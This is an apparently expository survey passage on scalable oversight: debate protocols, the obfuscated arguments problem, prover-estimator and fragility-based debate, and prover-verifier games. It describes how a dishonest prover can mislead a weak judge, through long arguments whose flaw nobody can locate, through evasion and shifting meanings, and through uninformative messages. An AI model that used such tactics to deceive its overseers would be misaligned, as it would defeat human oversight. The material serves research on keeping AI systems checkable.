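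The two models do not get the same reduction in work. The prover has to write down every gate, and the challenger has to find the wrong one. The proofs again assume unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the bound holds when the debaters have realistic limits, and whether debates between real language models show anything similar.

### Is it easier to refute a lie than to tell one?

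All of these results hold only if the challenger can find the false subclaim. Irving and colleagues used images of handwritten digits to test their assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The judge was a small neural network that had learned to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image. One named the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge.

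The judge identified 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels and 48.2% from four. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time with six pixels and 85.2% with four. The liar had to name its digit in advance in these debates, so the honest debater could pick pixels that counted against that particular digit. When the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance and won whenever the judge guessed wrong, the honest debater's success rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

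The result supports the assumption, but in a setting that favors it. Neither debater could misreport a pixel, and both chose their moves with a search program that could query the judge thousands of times per move. Nothing about the image was too hard for the honest debater to work out.

A long proof is a harder case. Irving and colleagues imagine a challenger claiming that the first mistake in a proof of thousands of pages is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. The prover replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition, and the two narrow the dispute to one inference. A judge may be able to check that inference without knowing what all its terms mean. Because the challenger has named the *first* mistake, it can't switch to another line whenever it loses the point. But Irving and colleagues question whether people are good at checking statements full of words they don't understand,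 and whether one side could slip in a flaw the other doesn't notice.

Training may also weaken the challenger. Both models could learn to be honest, then lose the skill of exposing lies because they no longer encounter any. One of them could then start lying again and win for a while. A pool of opponents saved from earlier in training can sometimes prevent this.

A single model can play both sides in training, which makes the two sides equally strong. Equal strength is enough to expose false arguments only if a model that can construct a false argument can also find the flaw in it.

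### Physics debates between people

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tried debate with people in all the roles. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup* two debaters who understood a physics problem well and a judge who didn't. One debater defended the right answer and the other a clearly worse one. The questions, from the book *Thinking Physics*, were short but confusing. One was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts.

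The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. They started with free-form exchanges, but these didn't work reliably even when capable, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or asked new ones to change the subject.

The team then made the debates recursive. In each round, both sides gave an argument of two to four claims in at most 250 characters and listed objections to the other's argument. The next round dealt with one disputed objection, and the judge decided the whole debate based on the last round. This made evasion harder, but the debaters found another way for the dishonest side to win.

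### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can locate

Barnes and Christiano named the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*. The dishonest debater gives a long argument for a false conclusion. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, so they know that a step must be wrong, but neither knows which. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being the wrong one.

A simple example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large secret primes. A prover claims that the number has no prime factors other than itself, and effortlessly splits this claim into two subclaims: it has none smaller than X, and none larger than X. The challenger can run a standard test showing that the number isn't prime, so it knows that at least one subclaim is false. But if it could always tell which one to attack, for any X, it could use this ability to find the factors,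 which is believed to be infeasible.

The prover can keep doing this. In a version that uses only logic, suppose the prover is defending a false statement F. It picks an unrelated statement A that neither side can settle and makes two subclaims, "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false, but nobody can say which. The prover can split each subclaim again with a fresh unsettled statement, and exactly one of the four resulting subclaims is false. After ten rounds, one of 1,024 subclaims is false.

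A judge might be suspicious of such strange arguments, and Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example would defeat debate in practice. The physics debates worried them more, because a similar strategy worked there in ordinary language. The dishonest debater looks for a relevant subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies their answer, then defends each part in the same way. Eventually they are either defending something true or have enough false assumptions to prove anything.

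As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could do this for every physics question they were studying. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so it is unclear how hard the flaws were to find.

### Why the judge can't tell the two cases apart

Suppose a claim needs all 99 of its subclaims to be true, and one is false. A challenger who can't see the flaw and picks a subclaim at random has a 1/99 chance of picking the false one. If the false subclaim splits into 99 more, one of them false, and that one splits the same way, a challenger picking at random each time reaches the false claim at the bottom with probability 1/99³, or 1/970,299.

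Repeating the debate until it reaches the flaw would probably take more work than having the judge read every small claim in the argument. A 95% chance of reaching the flaw at least once requires about 2.9 million debates, roughly three times the number of claims.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, prove that choosing the small claims more cleverly doesn't help if the only way to learn about them is to ask the judge. For an argument of this shape, any checker that is right 95% of the time, whether the claim is true or false, has to ask about roughly 873,000 of the 970,299 small claims. They also explain that the PSPACE theorem avoids this difficulty because it assumes a challenger that can determine directly which subclaims are false. Doing so may take far more computation than writing the subclaims did.

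To a judge, a debate over a false claim looks almost the same as a debate over a true one. In both, the prover says that a long argument is sound, and the challenger says that it contains a mistake but can't point to it. If the claim is true, the challenger is bluffing, and every small claim the judge examines is true. Even if the claim is false, 970,298 out of 970,299 small claims are true. A judge who starts undecided and sees one randomly chosen small claim confirmed should raise the probability that the whole claim is true from 50% to about 50.00003%.

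No simple rule about the burden of proof solves this. If the prover wins whenever the challenger can't produce a flaw, obfuscated arguments succeed, so the protocol isn't sound. Letting the challenger win by insisting that a flaw exists makes the protocol incomplete, because the challenger can then defeat any correct argument of the same size.

The challenger could try to persuade the judge that the prover's argument is suspicious because it is long and depends on every step, but honest arguments can have the same structure. Barnes and Christiano drew up two honest arguments for comparison, and each already had around 30 steps when less than half of it was written. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single step, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably too much to ask.

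An expert may also sense that an argument approaches a problem in a needlessly messy way. That sense comes from having solved many similar problems, and the expert may not be able to justify it in a way a layperson could check.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the same failure in terms of the amount of computation required. Suppose an AI's reasoning has 1,000 steps, and each takes another 1,000 steps to explain to a person, so a full explanation has a million steps. In a two-level debate, the prover writes out its 1,000 steps and then explains only the one that the challenger disputes, for a total of 2,000. But if one of the first 1,000 steps is wrong and neither side knows which, the challenger has to go through all 1,000 explanations, which again takes a million steps.

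### Cross-examination and other remedies

The OpenAI team had already repaired several other weaknesses. The most important repair was cross-examination, which dealt with ambiguity. In a debate about an iceberg with an air bubble in it, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice and the air together, whose displacement doesn't increase, or the ice alone, whose displacement does increase but without making the water spill over. The debater switched between the two meanings depending on which step the opponent attacked.

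In cross-examination, as Barnes and colleagues describe it, a debater can question a copy of its opponent saved when the opponent made the statement. The copy doesn't know which step has since been attacked, so it can't adapt its answer. If it says "ice only", the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it says "ice and air", the honest debater attacks the claim about what sinks. If the copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. Models are easy to copy but people aren't, so one substitute in human debates was a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that statement.

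(Brown-Cohen and colleagues also use the word "cross-examination", but for the procedure in which one side writes out a computation and the other names a faulty gate.)

In theory, this kind of questioning extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and can be checked in exponential time. The copies commit the prover to more detail than would fit in what the judge reads. But the proof again assumes debaters have unlimited computing power.

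Cross-examination exposes a prover that gives inconsistent answers, but the prover of an obfuscated argument can define each subclaim precisely and answer every question consistently. Its saved copies can't locate the flaw either, so questioning them can't reveal it.

The other repairs also leave the challenger to find the false subclaim. To stop a dishonest debater from returning to the same question forever, the team made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose where the debate went next. They also changed how they scored probabilities. If a statement has a 98% chance of being true and the dishonest debater says 99.99%, a judge who rewards the better guess will prefer that debater 98% of the time. A proper scoring rule removes the incentive to exaggerate, because it gives the best expected score to a debater who states the probability they believe.

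A reader of the 2020 write-up suggested that both sides write out their whole arguments in advance, in language the judge can follow, and then quote from each other's text. The reply was that this works, but only for arguments short enough to write out. If the debaters can only do polynomial-time work, Barnes and Christiano would trust debate only for problems in the complexity class MA, where a prover writes down a complete proof of polynomial length and an efficient verifier checks it using random choices. MA is believed to be much smaller than PSPACE.

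Barnes and Christiano were more hopeful about arguments that stay correct unless many steps are wrong, like the robust computations that suit spot checks. Later, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, and Li and colleagues built protocols around similar conditions. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, the prover instead writes out the argument in full.

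Both approaches exclude much of what experts know. A physicist's intuitions from years of solving problems may justify 90% confidence in an answer, yet the physicist may be unable to write, in a reasonable time, an argument that supports the same confidence and that a layperson could check line by line. Barnes and Christiano expect AI models to acquire similar knowledge from patterns in their training data, and they think many important decisions will depend on it.

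## Debate rules for a challenger of limited ability

Recursive debate needs a challenger that can find a false subclaim, which is infeasible when the argument is obfuscated. Three later protocols let a challenger win with roughly the same computing power as the prover. The burden falls mainly on provers with correct claims, who must either write out the whole argument or use only arguments that still hold if a few subclaims are wrong. The papers on these protocols are theoretical and report no trials with language models.

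### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* requires that an honest debater be able to win with a feasible amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and that the judge do far less work than the debaters. The simplest version works like the circuit debates, with written reasoning steps in place of gates, so the judge checks only the step that the challenger names. For an argument of T steps, each honest debater does work on the order of T log T, and the judge needs at most one human judgment, however large T is.

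Obfuscation fails in this protocol because the prover must explain every step. Suppose the prover claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below some number X. In recursive debate, it can assert this and wait to see whether the challenger disputes it. Here it must write out a proof, which will be either an infeasibly long list of failed divisions or a shorter text with a faulty step. Each step is easy to check, so the challenger can find the fault by reading the text once, in about the time it took to write.

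Human judgment complicates matters, because two people may answer the same question differently. The protocol for this case treats each answer as random, with some probability of being yes. Irving and colleagues had noticed that a prover could then choose the noise to suit itself. To prevent this, the two debaters generate the noise together, one step at a time:

1. The prover states the probability that a person would answer yes at this step.
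2. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1. The protocol adds the two and drops any whole part.
3. If the result is no greater than the stated probability, the answer at this step is yes. Otherwise it is no.
4. The challenger may stop the debate and dispute the stated probability. The judge then puts the question to many people and rejects the claim if the share who say yes is too far from what the prover stated.
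5. If the challenger never stops the debate, the final answer stands.

Suppose the prover states a 40% probability of yes and supplies the number 0.62, while the challenger supplies 0.75. The sum is 1.37, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.37. This is below 0.40, so the answer is yes. The result is truly random if at least one of the two numbers is. Separate copies of the models supply the numbers, so neither side can choose its number based on the other's.

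In the paper's example, the prover reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. It excludes one study and predicts that 75% of people would see a clear flaw in its method. If the challenger disputes the prediction, human raters look at the study, and the prover wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

Small errors in the stated probabilities can add up. A prover could shift each of 1,000 probabilities by a tenth of a percentage point, staying close to the truth at every step, and still reverse the outcome. The theorem therefore covers only computations in which changing every probability by at most ε changes the probability of the final answer by at most Kε, for some moderate number K. For these computations, a prover with a correct claim wins at least 60% of the time, and one with a false claim at most 40%. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result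 widens this gap.

The number of human answers needed to settle a dispute grows with K² but not with the length of the argument. With K = 1, the constants in the published protocol give about 20 million answers to the one disputed question, though a tighter analysis might lower this figure.

This approach requires the prover to write out the full argument in steps that people could check. A model that writes software would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. If an argument splits into 99 subclaims at each of three levels, the judge still answers only one question, but the prover has to write out 970,299 small claims and the challenger has to read them. Li and colleagues consider this infeasible in most cases. The requirement also excludes conclusions for which no feasible written argument exists, such as those that rest on a physicist's intuition.

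The debaters must also predict human answers accurately. In training, people answer only the judge's questions, and the models rely on their own predictions for everything else. Once the prover is in use, no person takes part, and its output stands unless the challenger objects. The paper leaves open what happens if the models' predictions are only roughly right, or if the human judges are wrong about some kinds of question.

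### Estimating where a flaw may lie

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) announced a protocol that keeps the recursion, so the prover expands only a small part of its argument. The July 2026 version of the full paper, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, corrects an error in the main theorem of the earlier preprint.

The challenger no longer has to find the false subclaim. It acts as an estimator, whose only task is to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, and the prover has to show where the estimates are wrong:

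1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator states the probability that the right answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right. It then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator states how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is. Together these figures imply a new probability for the original claim.
4. If the new probability differs from the old one in the direction the prover named, the prover gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses. The estimator's payoff is the exact opposite.
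5. The prover picks a subclaim, and the two go through steps 2 to 4 again, starting from the estimator's probability for that subclaim.
6. At the last level, the judge decides whether the claim is true, and the payoff depends on how far the estimator's probability was from the judge's answer.

Suppose a prover defends a false claim with 99 subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. In ordinary debate, the challenger would have to guess the false one. Under these rules, it can truthfully say that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be false, which gives every subclaim a 98/99 chance of being true.

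The prover now has to find a subclaim whose estimate is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If it picks one at random and says the estimate is too low, it is right 98 times out of 99 and gains 1/99 each time. The other time, it picks the false subclaim and loses 98/99, which exactly cancels the gains. The prover is therefore no longer protected by not knowing where the flaw is. To profit, it would have to know something about the flaw's location that the estimates don't reflect.

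Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare the estimator to a code reviewer. A reviewer who can't find a bug may still see from the structure of the code where bugs are likely, and ask for tests. A programmer whose code works can supply the tests. If the code contains a bug that neither can find, the programmer can't show that any particular doubt is exaggerated.

### Why the argument must be stable

An estimator can also use this freedom dishonestly. Suppose a claim depends on all 99 of its subclaims, and the claim and all the subclaims are true. The estimator says that the claim is false because one of the subclaims is false, but that it doesn't know which one. The prover knows that every subclaim is true, but the estimate for each is off by only 1/99, so the prover can gain very little by disputing any of them.

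The protocol therefore works for honest provers only if their arguments are stable. An argument is ρ-stable at a given split if, for every ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim's stated truth value is wrong with probability at most ε. An argument that needs all 99 of its subclaims has ρ = 99, because the conclusion can be certain to be wrong even when each subclaim has only a 1/99 probability of being wrong. When ρ is small, an estimator can't reverse the conclusion without making a large error about some subclaim.

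The payoffs grow by a factor of ρ at each level to make up for errors that shrink on the way down. Take ρ = 4 and an argument with two rounds of splitting. The weights are 1/64 for agreement with the opening estimate, 1/16 for the first comparison, 1/4 for the second and 1 for the comparison with the judge. Suppose the estimator gives a true claim a probability of zero, which gains it 1/64. It can then do one of three things:

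- It can estimate the first subclaims honestly. They imply that the claim is true, so the estimator is off by 1 and loses 1/16.
- It can keep its first-round estimates consistent with the lie and be honest in the second round. Because ρ = 4, at least one first-round estimate is then off by 1/4 or more. The prover pursues that subclaim, and the estimator loses at least 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16.
- It can lie in both rounds. An error of at least 1/16 is left for the judge to expose, and this costs the estimator at least 1/16.

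It loses more than it gained in every case, so its best strategy is to be honest from the start. The theorem also requires the prover to know the correct answer to every subclaim in its own argument. Without this knowledge, the prover can't pursue the right subclaim.

Soundness doesn't depend on stability. If a dishonest prover offers an unstable argument full of subclaims that nobody can settle, the estimator can still give accurate probabilities and keep the prover from gaining anything. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore describe stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety. One way to achieve stability is to support each claim with many pieces of evidence and let the majority decide, but they note that the protocol is then safe only if the evidence is independent, which it doesn't check. For example, twenty papers that use the same faulty dataset can all be wrong together.

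### A guarantee on average

For any fixed prover in a debate with d levels, some estimator can limit the prover's average payoff to its share of correct answers divided by ρ^(d+1), plus a small error term. A prover that always answers correctly can guarantee itself 1/ρ^(d+1). With ρ = 4 and three levels, this is 1/256, so a prover that answers 5% of the questions wrong gives up only about 1/5,000 per debate. Detecting a difference this small during training would take many debates.

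These payoffs are averages over a set of questions, and on some questions a wrong answer could have a higher payoff than the right one. The theorem supports a training method, because a prover that maximises its average payoff will answer almost every question correctly. However, a single debate can't establish whether a particular answer is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the prover's error rate stays below 5ε if, among other conditions, the share of questions without a stable argument is at most ε/ρ^(d+1). In the example, a bound of 5% requires that share to be at most one question in 25,600.

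The guarantee holds at a Stackelberg equilibrium in which the prover commits first and the estimator then adapts to it. The proof needs this order because it builds the estimator from many queries to the prover's strategy. The prover therefore can't use knowledge that its opponent lacks, but an estimator that works against one prover may fail against another. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover during training.

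The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists but gives no practical way to find one. It starts with equal probabilities for all combinations of true and false subclaims, then corrects these probabilities whenever a test based on the prover's moves could distinguish them from the truth. Relatively few corrections are enough, but each requires knowing the right answers, which could take exponential time to compute. It isn't known whether ordinary training can reach a similar estimator another way.

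The estimator must also assign a probability to each of the 2^q combinations of q subclaims, and the bound on its size grows with 2^(3q). That factor is about a billion for ten subclaims and about 2.5 × 10⁸⁹ for 99. The theorem is therefore useful in practice only if each claim splits into a handful of subclaims.

### Measuring how fragile an argument is

In Li and colleagues' protocol, published in October 2026, the challenger again doesn't need to know which subclaims are false. It checks whether the argument is too fragile. If it isn't, the challenger picks a subclaim at random, using carefully chosen probabilities. The protocol covers the same arguments as prover-estimator debate, because an argument is ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity is at most ρ.

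This number, the fractional block sensitivity, depends on the rule that combines the subclaims, such as "the majority decides", and on the truth values that the prover gives them. A set of subclaims is a sensitive block if changing all their values at once reverses the conclusion. Each subclaim gets a weight of zero or more, and the weights in every sensitive block must add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. Finding it is a linear program, a standard type of problem that involves minimising a sum subject to linear constraints.

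Suppose a drug counts as effective if one large trial is sound and at least two of three small trials support it. The prover says all four subclaims are true. The large trial is a sensitive block by itself, so it needs a weight of 1. Any two small trials also form a sensitive block, so each small trial needs a weight of 1/2. The weights add up to 2.5.

The challenger picks each subclaim with a probability proportional to its weight, which is 40% for the large trial and 20% for each small one. It therefore has a 40% chance of picking a false subclaim whether the prover lied about the large trial or about two small ones. If it picked all four with equal probability, it would find a lie about the large trial only 25% of the time, so a dishonest prover would lie about that one.

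The protocol runs as follows, with a limit ρ that everybody knows in advance:

1. The prover states whether the claim is true.
2. It splits the claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. It loses at once if the combining rule, applied to these values, doesn't give its own answer.
3. The challenger solves the linear program. If the weights add up to more than ρ, the prover loses.
4. Otherwise, the challenger picks a subclaim at random using the weights. The prover has to defend the value it gave that subclaim, and the two return to step 2.
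5. After d rounds, the judge decides whether the last subclaim is true. The prover wins if its answer matches the judge's.

An honest prover with a sufficiently stable argument always wins, whatever the challenger does.

### Why a false claim gets caught

Suppose the prover gives the wrong answer about the current claim. Correcting all the wrong values it gave the subclaims would reverse that answer, so the wrong subclaims form a sensitive block and their weights add up to at least 1. All the weights add up to at most ρ, because otherwise the prover would already have lost. The challenger therefore picks a wrong subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ.

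If it does, the prover must again defend a wrong answer in the next round, and the same reasoning applies. After d rounds, the prover is still defending a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d, in which case the judge rejects it. The challenger never has to know which subclaims are wrong.

Li and colleagues give the example of a claim that counts as true if most papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and the prover says that 66 of them qualify. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers qualify, so the prover is lying about at least 17 of the 66. Each of the 66 gets a weight of 1/17 and the rest get zero, so the weights total 66/17, or about 3.9. The challenger picks one of the 66 at random and has at least a 17/66 chance, slightly more than one in four, of picking a lie.

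With ρ = 4 and three levels of this kind, one run catches a false claim with probability at least 1/64, and 191 runs catch it at least once with probability at least 95%. Each run ends with one question to the judge, so the judge answers 191 questions, compared with about 2.9 million when an argument needs all 99 subclaims at every level.

If the prover had said that 50 of the 99 papers qualify, a single lie could reverse the result. Each of the 50 would need a weight of 1, so the total would be 50, and the prover would lose immediately because the limit is 4. The smallest count that passes is 66, because 65 gives a total slightly above 4.

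This excludes some true claims. If 60 papers support a claim, the total is 60/11, or about 5.5, and an honest prover loses unless it finds another way to argue the point. It could claim 66 papers instead, but it would then have to defend six lies, and a random pick from the 66 would have a 9% chance of hitting one. A higher limit admits more arguments but needs more runs, and the number of runs multiplies with each level. With ρ = 4 and ten levels, reaching 95% takes about 3.1 million runs.

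### What the challenger still has to do

Honest play is a dominant strategy for both sides in this protocol on every question. The challenger's odds depend only on the combining rule and the values the prover stated, so the challenger doesn't have to adapt to a particular prover's habits. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable than in prover-estimator debate.

The challenger also needs no special skill, because it only solves a linear program and draws a random number, which an ordinary program can do. With q subclaims, the linear program can have one constraint for every nonempty set of them, or 2^q − 1 in all, which would be far too many for 99 subclaims. But simple rules such as majority have enough symmetry that the weights can be calculated in a line of arithmetic.

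Somebody still has to confirm that the subclaims settle the claim. A prover could choose 99 papers that favour its conclusion and leave out the rest, and the fragility test would not detect this, because it uses only the values and the rule. Li and colleagues assume that humans can easily check whether a split is valid, and a prover that proposes an invalid one loses. For a list of papers, this means checking that the search was fair and complete, which may be harder than checking any one paper.

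The theorem also assumes that the judge is always right. An honest prover would then win all 191 runs, so a single loss proves that the claim is false. But real judges make mistakes, and if the judge has an independent 1% chance of being wrong in each run, an honest prover wins all 191 only about 15% of the time. The protocol could allow a few losses, but distinguishing honest from dishonest provers would then require more runs.

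### Why no protocol of this kind does much better

Li and colleagues give a general lower bound on the number of questions, which nearly matches the number their protocol uses. The minimum of 873,000 questions for an argument that needs all 99 subclaims at every level is one case of this bound. They treat the challenger and the judge as one checker that can see the prover's whole argument and exchange any messages with the prover, but can learn whether the smallest claims are true only by asking for human judgments. They also assume that each of these claims is a different question. If every split in the argument has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker that is right 95% of the time, whether the conclusion is true or false, must ask at least 0.9 × ρ^d questions, where d is the number of levels. With ρ = 4 and three levels, the minimum is 58 questions, while the protocol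 uses 191.

The proof starts with an argument whose conclusion is true and finds a part of it that the checker rarely queries. If the sensitivity is high, the argument has many sensitive blocks that overlap little. The checker can't cover them all with a limited number of queries, so at least one block receives no more than a 1/ρ share of them. Reversing the truth values in that block makes the conclusion false, but the checker detects the change only if it queries the block. With several levels, the same reasoning applies inside each branch, and the shares multiply to 1/ρ^d.

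The bound counts the challenger's questions as well as the judge's, so it doesn't conflict with debates in which the judge answers only one question. In doubly-efficient debate, the judge needs only one question because the challenger has already worked through every step. In the million-step computation, each halving produces two subclaims that must both be true, so ρ = 2. After twenty halvings, ρ^d is 1,048,576, and the bound requires more than 940,000 questions. A challenger that can rerun the program finds the fault in twenty rounds because it can work out the correct states itself, but halving doesn't help a challenger that can only choose at random.

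Therefore, no efficient protocol in this model can verify a correct argument that depends on every one of its steps. A proof with 1,000 necessary steps has a sensitivity of 1,000 even if every step is right, and so does a contract in which each of 1,000 passages has to be sound.

Li and colleagues consider this restriction natural because people should distrust an argument that relies on many uncertain judgments and fails if one of them is wrong. The arithmetic supports this when the judgments are uncertain. If people judge each step correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, they get every step of a 1,000-step argument right about once in 23,000 attempts. But people who rely on a contract still need to know about a single bad clause in it, whether or not their judgments are reliable.

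Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having the prover supply machine-checkable Lean proofs for its mathematical subclaims and using debate for claims that rest on a body of imperfect evidence. They hope, optimistically by their own account, that all the claims that matter fall into one of these two groups. A claim about a contract with one decisive clause doesn't clearly fit into either.

The bound might not hold if the checker could do more than ask people questions. The checker in classical interactive proofs does more, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that these methods could extend to human judgment, since this would mean reading the code behind a person's decisions. They also ask whether a protocol could make better use of a challenger that can solve the same problems as the prover, an ability their own protocol does not use. They leave both possibilities open.

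### Comparison with spot checks of a single prover

Chen and colleagues' single-prover protocols rely on a similar condition, ε-robustness. If every human answer in an ε-robust computation gets the same weight, the weights total 1/ε, so the fractional block sensitivity for one split is at most about 1/ε, or 20 for a computation that is 5% robust.

Unequal weights can do much better. Suppose a claim is true if one crucial experiment is sound and most of 999 papers support it, and the prover says that the experiment is sound and all 999 papers agree. One false answer out of 1,000 is enough to reverse the result, so the computation has almost no robustness. A verifier that checks answers at random would again need 950 checks for a 95% chance of finding a lie about the experiment. The linear program gives the experiment a weight of 1 and each paper a weight of 1/500, for a total of just under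 3, so the challenger picks the experiment about one time in three. If the claim is false, eight picks give more than a 95% chance of finding a lie, whether about the experiment or the papers.

In the example with 66 of 99 papers, the improvement is smaller. Random checks over all 99 papers find a lie at least 17% of the time, compared with 26% when the challenger skips the 33 papers that the prover says don't support the claim. With three levels, reaching 95% confidence would take about 590 random checks of the smallest claims, compared with 191 runs.

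Li and colleagues nevertheless regard the two frameworks as incomparable. Chen and colleagues' verifier needs an explicit description of the whole computation before it starts. The debate protocol needs only the combining rule in advance, and the prover can work out the subclaims as it goes, so the protocol could handle a task for which nobody can write full instructions. The prover also has to expand only the branch that the challenger picks in each run, instead of committing to every answer at the outset. But Chen and colleagues' condition applies to the computation as a whole, while the debate protocol imposes its limit at every split, so an argument with a single fragile split fails even if that split barely affects the final answer.

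## Training a prover and its verifier against each other

When nobody can write down a procedure for checking a task, a neural network can act as the verifier and try to learn one. It trains against a prover rewarded for getting its claims accepted, so its training includes false claims made to look true, which it has to learn to reject.

Anil and colleagues introduced this setup in 2021 as the prover-verifier game. Their prover always argues that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes, while the verifier tries to answer correctly. Both gain from clear evidence when the correct answer is yes, but when it is no, the prover can gain only by misleading the verifier. The verifier must be too weak to find the answer alone, or it would not need the prover's messages.

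The goal is a complete and sound proof system. Whether the game leads there depends on who commits to a strategy first.

### Why the verifier has to move first

A player's strategy is its trained weights, which determine how it responds to every question. Suppose the prover fixes its strategy first, the verifier adapts to it, and half of the claims are true. If the prover's messages reveal which claims are true, the verifier might learn to give "yes" a probability of 99% for true claims and 1% for false ones. The prover's loss, the negative logarithm of the probability of "yes", is then about 0.01 on true claims and 4.6 on false ones, or 2.3 on average. If the prover instead sends the same meaningless message every time, the verifier can do no better than give "yes" a probability of 50%, and the prover's loss is only 0.69. A prover that moves first therefore does best to reveal nothing, a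 failure that Anil and colleagues call "flood-the-zone".

If the verifier commits first, the prover must respond to a fixed rule. If that rule accepts only genuine evidence, the prover's best strategy is to supply such evidence for true claims, and it can gain nothing on false ones. Anil and colleagues prove that the equilibria in this case are exactly the complete and sound proof systems. If a pair of strategies were not complete and sound, the verifier could lower its loss by switching to a rule that made the system so, because the prover would then respond with correct proofs. Anil and colleagues assume that the verifier can learn a perfect, deterministic rule.

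The verifier must also commit to a strategy before it sees the question. Otherwise it could choose "always answer yes" whenever the correct answer was yes, and it would learn nothing about checking. The table covers all eight possible orders.

| Order of events | Is every complete and sound system an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium complete and sound? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier commits, then the prover commits and the question appears, in either order | yes | yes | nothing |
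| Both commit at once, then the question appears | yes | no | the verifier ignores the prover |
| Prover commits, then the verifier, then the question appears | no | no | the prover sends noise |
| The question appears before the verifier commits (four orders) | no | no | the verifier gives a constant answer |

### Two small tests

The theorems describe equilibria but don't show that training finds them. Anil and colleagues prove that it does in one very simple game. The prover sees a bit and wants the verifier to answer 1. It can send one token only when the bit is 1, another only when the bit is 0, and several meaningless tokens in either case. If both players learn at the same time, ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps, produces a verifier that answers 1 only when it sees the token reserved for a bit of 1. If the prover leads, it ends up sending only meaningless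 tokens.

They also trained networks on 10 × 10-pixel images in red and blue, each with one plus sign. The prover was trained to convince the verifier that the plus was blue. The verifier could examine only part of the image, so it relied on the prover to choose which part. The prover learned to send the location of a blue plus if there was one, and otherwise the location of the patch that looked most like one.

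A verifier's accuracy during training can be misleading, because the verifier may have learned to spot a habit of the prover it trained with instead of checking the evidence. Anil and colleagues therefore froze the verifier and kept training the prover. They also directly adjusted the numbers in the prover's messages to make them as convincing as possible. In the image task, the verifier's specificity, the share of false claims it rejected, was 1.0 against the retrained prover and 0.99 against the adjusted messages, and it still accepted every true claim. A verifier trained with a prover that always cooperated scored 0.0 on both tests. The paper sometimes calls this score precision, but a verifier that accepts every true claim can't have a precision of zero, so the score must be specificity.

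### More rounds, more provers

In these tests, the prover sends one message and the verifier can't ask questions, so the game lacks much of the power of interactive proofs. Hammond and Adam-Day describe this game, debate, and several new protocols in a common framework. Each protocol specifies who can read which messages, who may write at each point, and who gives the verdict. The framework assumes that every prover can solve the problem, that the verifier can't solve it alone, and that the provers' and verifier's interests don't fully align.

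| Protocol | Provers | Verifiers | Rounds | Problems it can decide in theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anil and colleagues' game | 1 | 1 | 2 | NP |
| Merlin-Arthur classifier | 2 | 1 | 2 | MA |
| Debate | 2 | 1 | any number | PSPACE |
| Neural interactive proof | 1 | 1 | any number | PSPACE |
| Neural interactive proof, two provers | 2 | 1 | any number | NEXP |
| Zero-knowledge version, one prover | 1 | 3 | any number | PSPACE |
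| Zero-knowledge version, two provers | 2 | 3 | any number | NEXP |

In a Merlin-Arthur classifier, one prover helps the verifier and the other misleads it, and the verifier isn't told which one sent a message. In the neural interactive proof with two provers, the provers have the same loss but can't communicate during the questioning, so the verifier can compare their answers.

The zero-knowledge versions are meant to keep the verifier from learning anything except the answer, which could make it harder to copy a model by questioning it. One additional verifier tries to extract information, and another tries to imitate the conversation without talking to the prover. If the imitation is indistinguishable from the real conversation, the prover has revealed nothing beyond the answer.

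Hammond and Adam-Day argue that Anil and colleagues' equivalence fails when the verifier may toss coins and make errors. In one example, a verifier accepts every true claim and accepts each false claim with probability at most 5/8. This is a valid proof system, because the completeness error of 0 and the soundness error of 5/8 add up to less than 1. But it isn't an equilibrium, because the prover gets one false claim accepted with probability 3/8 when a different message would raise this to 5/8.

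Changing the losses from averages to worst cases restores the equivalence. If ε_c is the highest error rate on any true claim and ε_s is the highest on any false claim, the verifier's loss is ε_c + ε_s and the prover's is ε_c − ε_s. When a valid proof system exists for the problem, a pair of strategies is a valid system exactly when it is an approximate equilibrium in which the verifier leads. A similar theorem covers two provers. For the zero-knowledge version with one prover, the paper proves only one direction, that an equilibrium gives a zero-knowledge proof.

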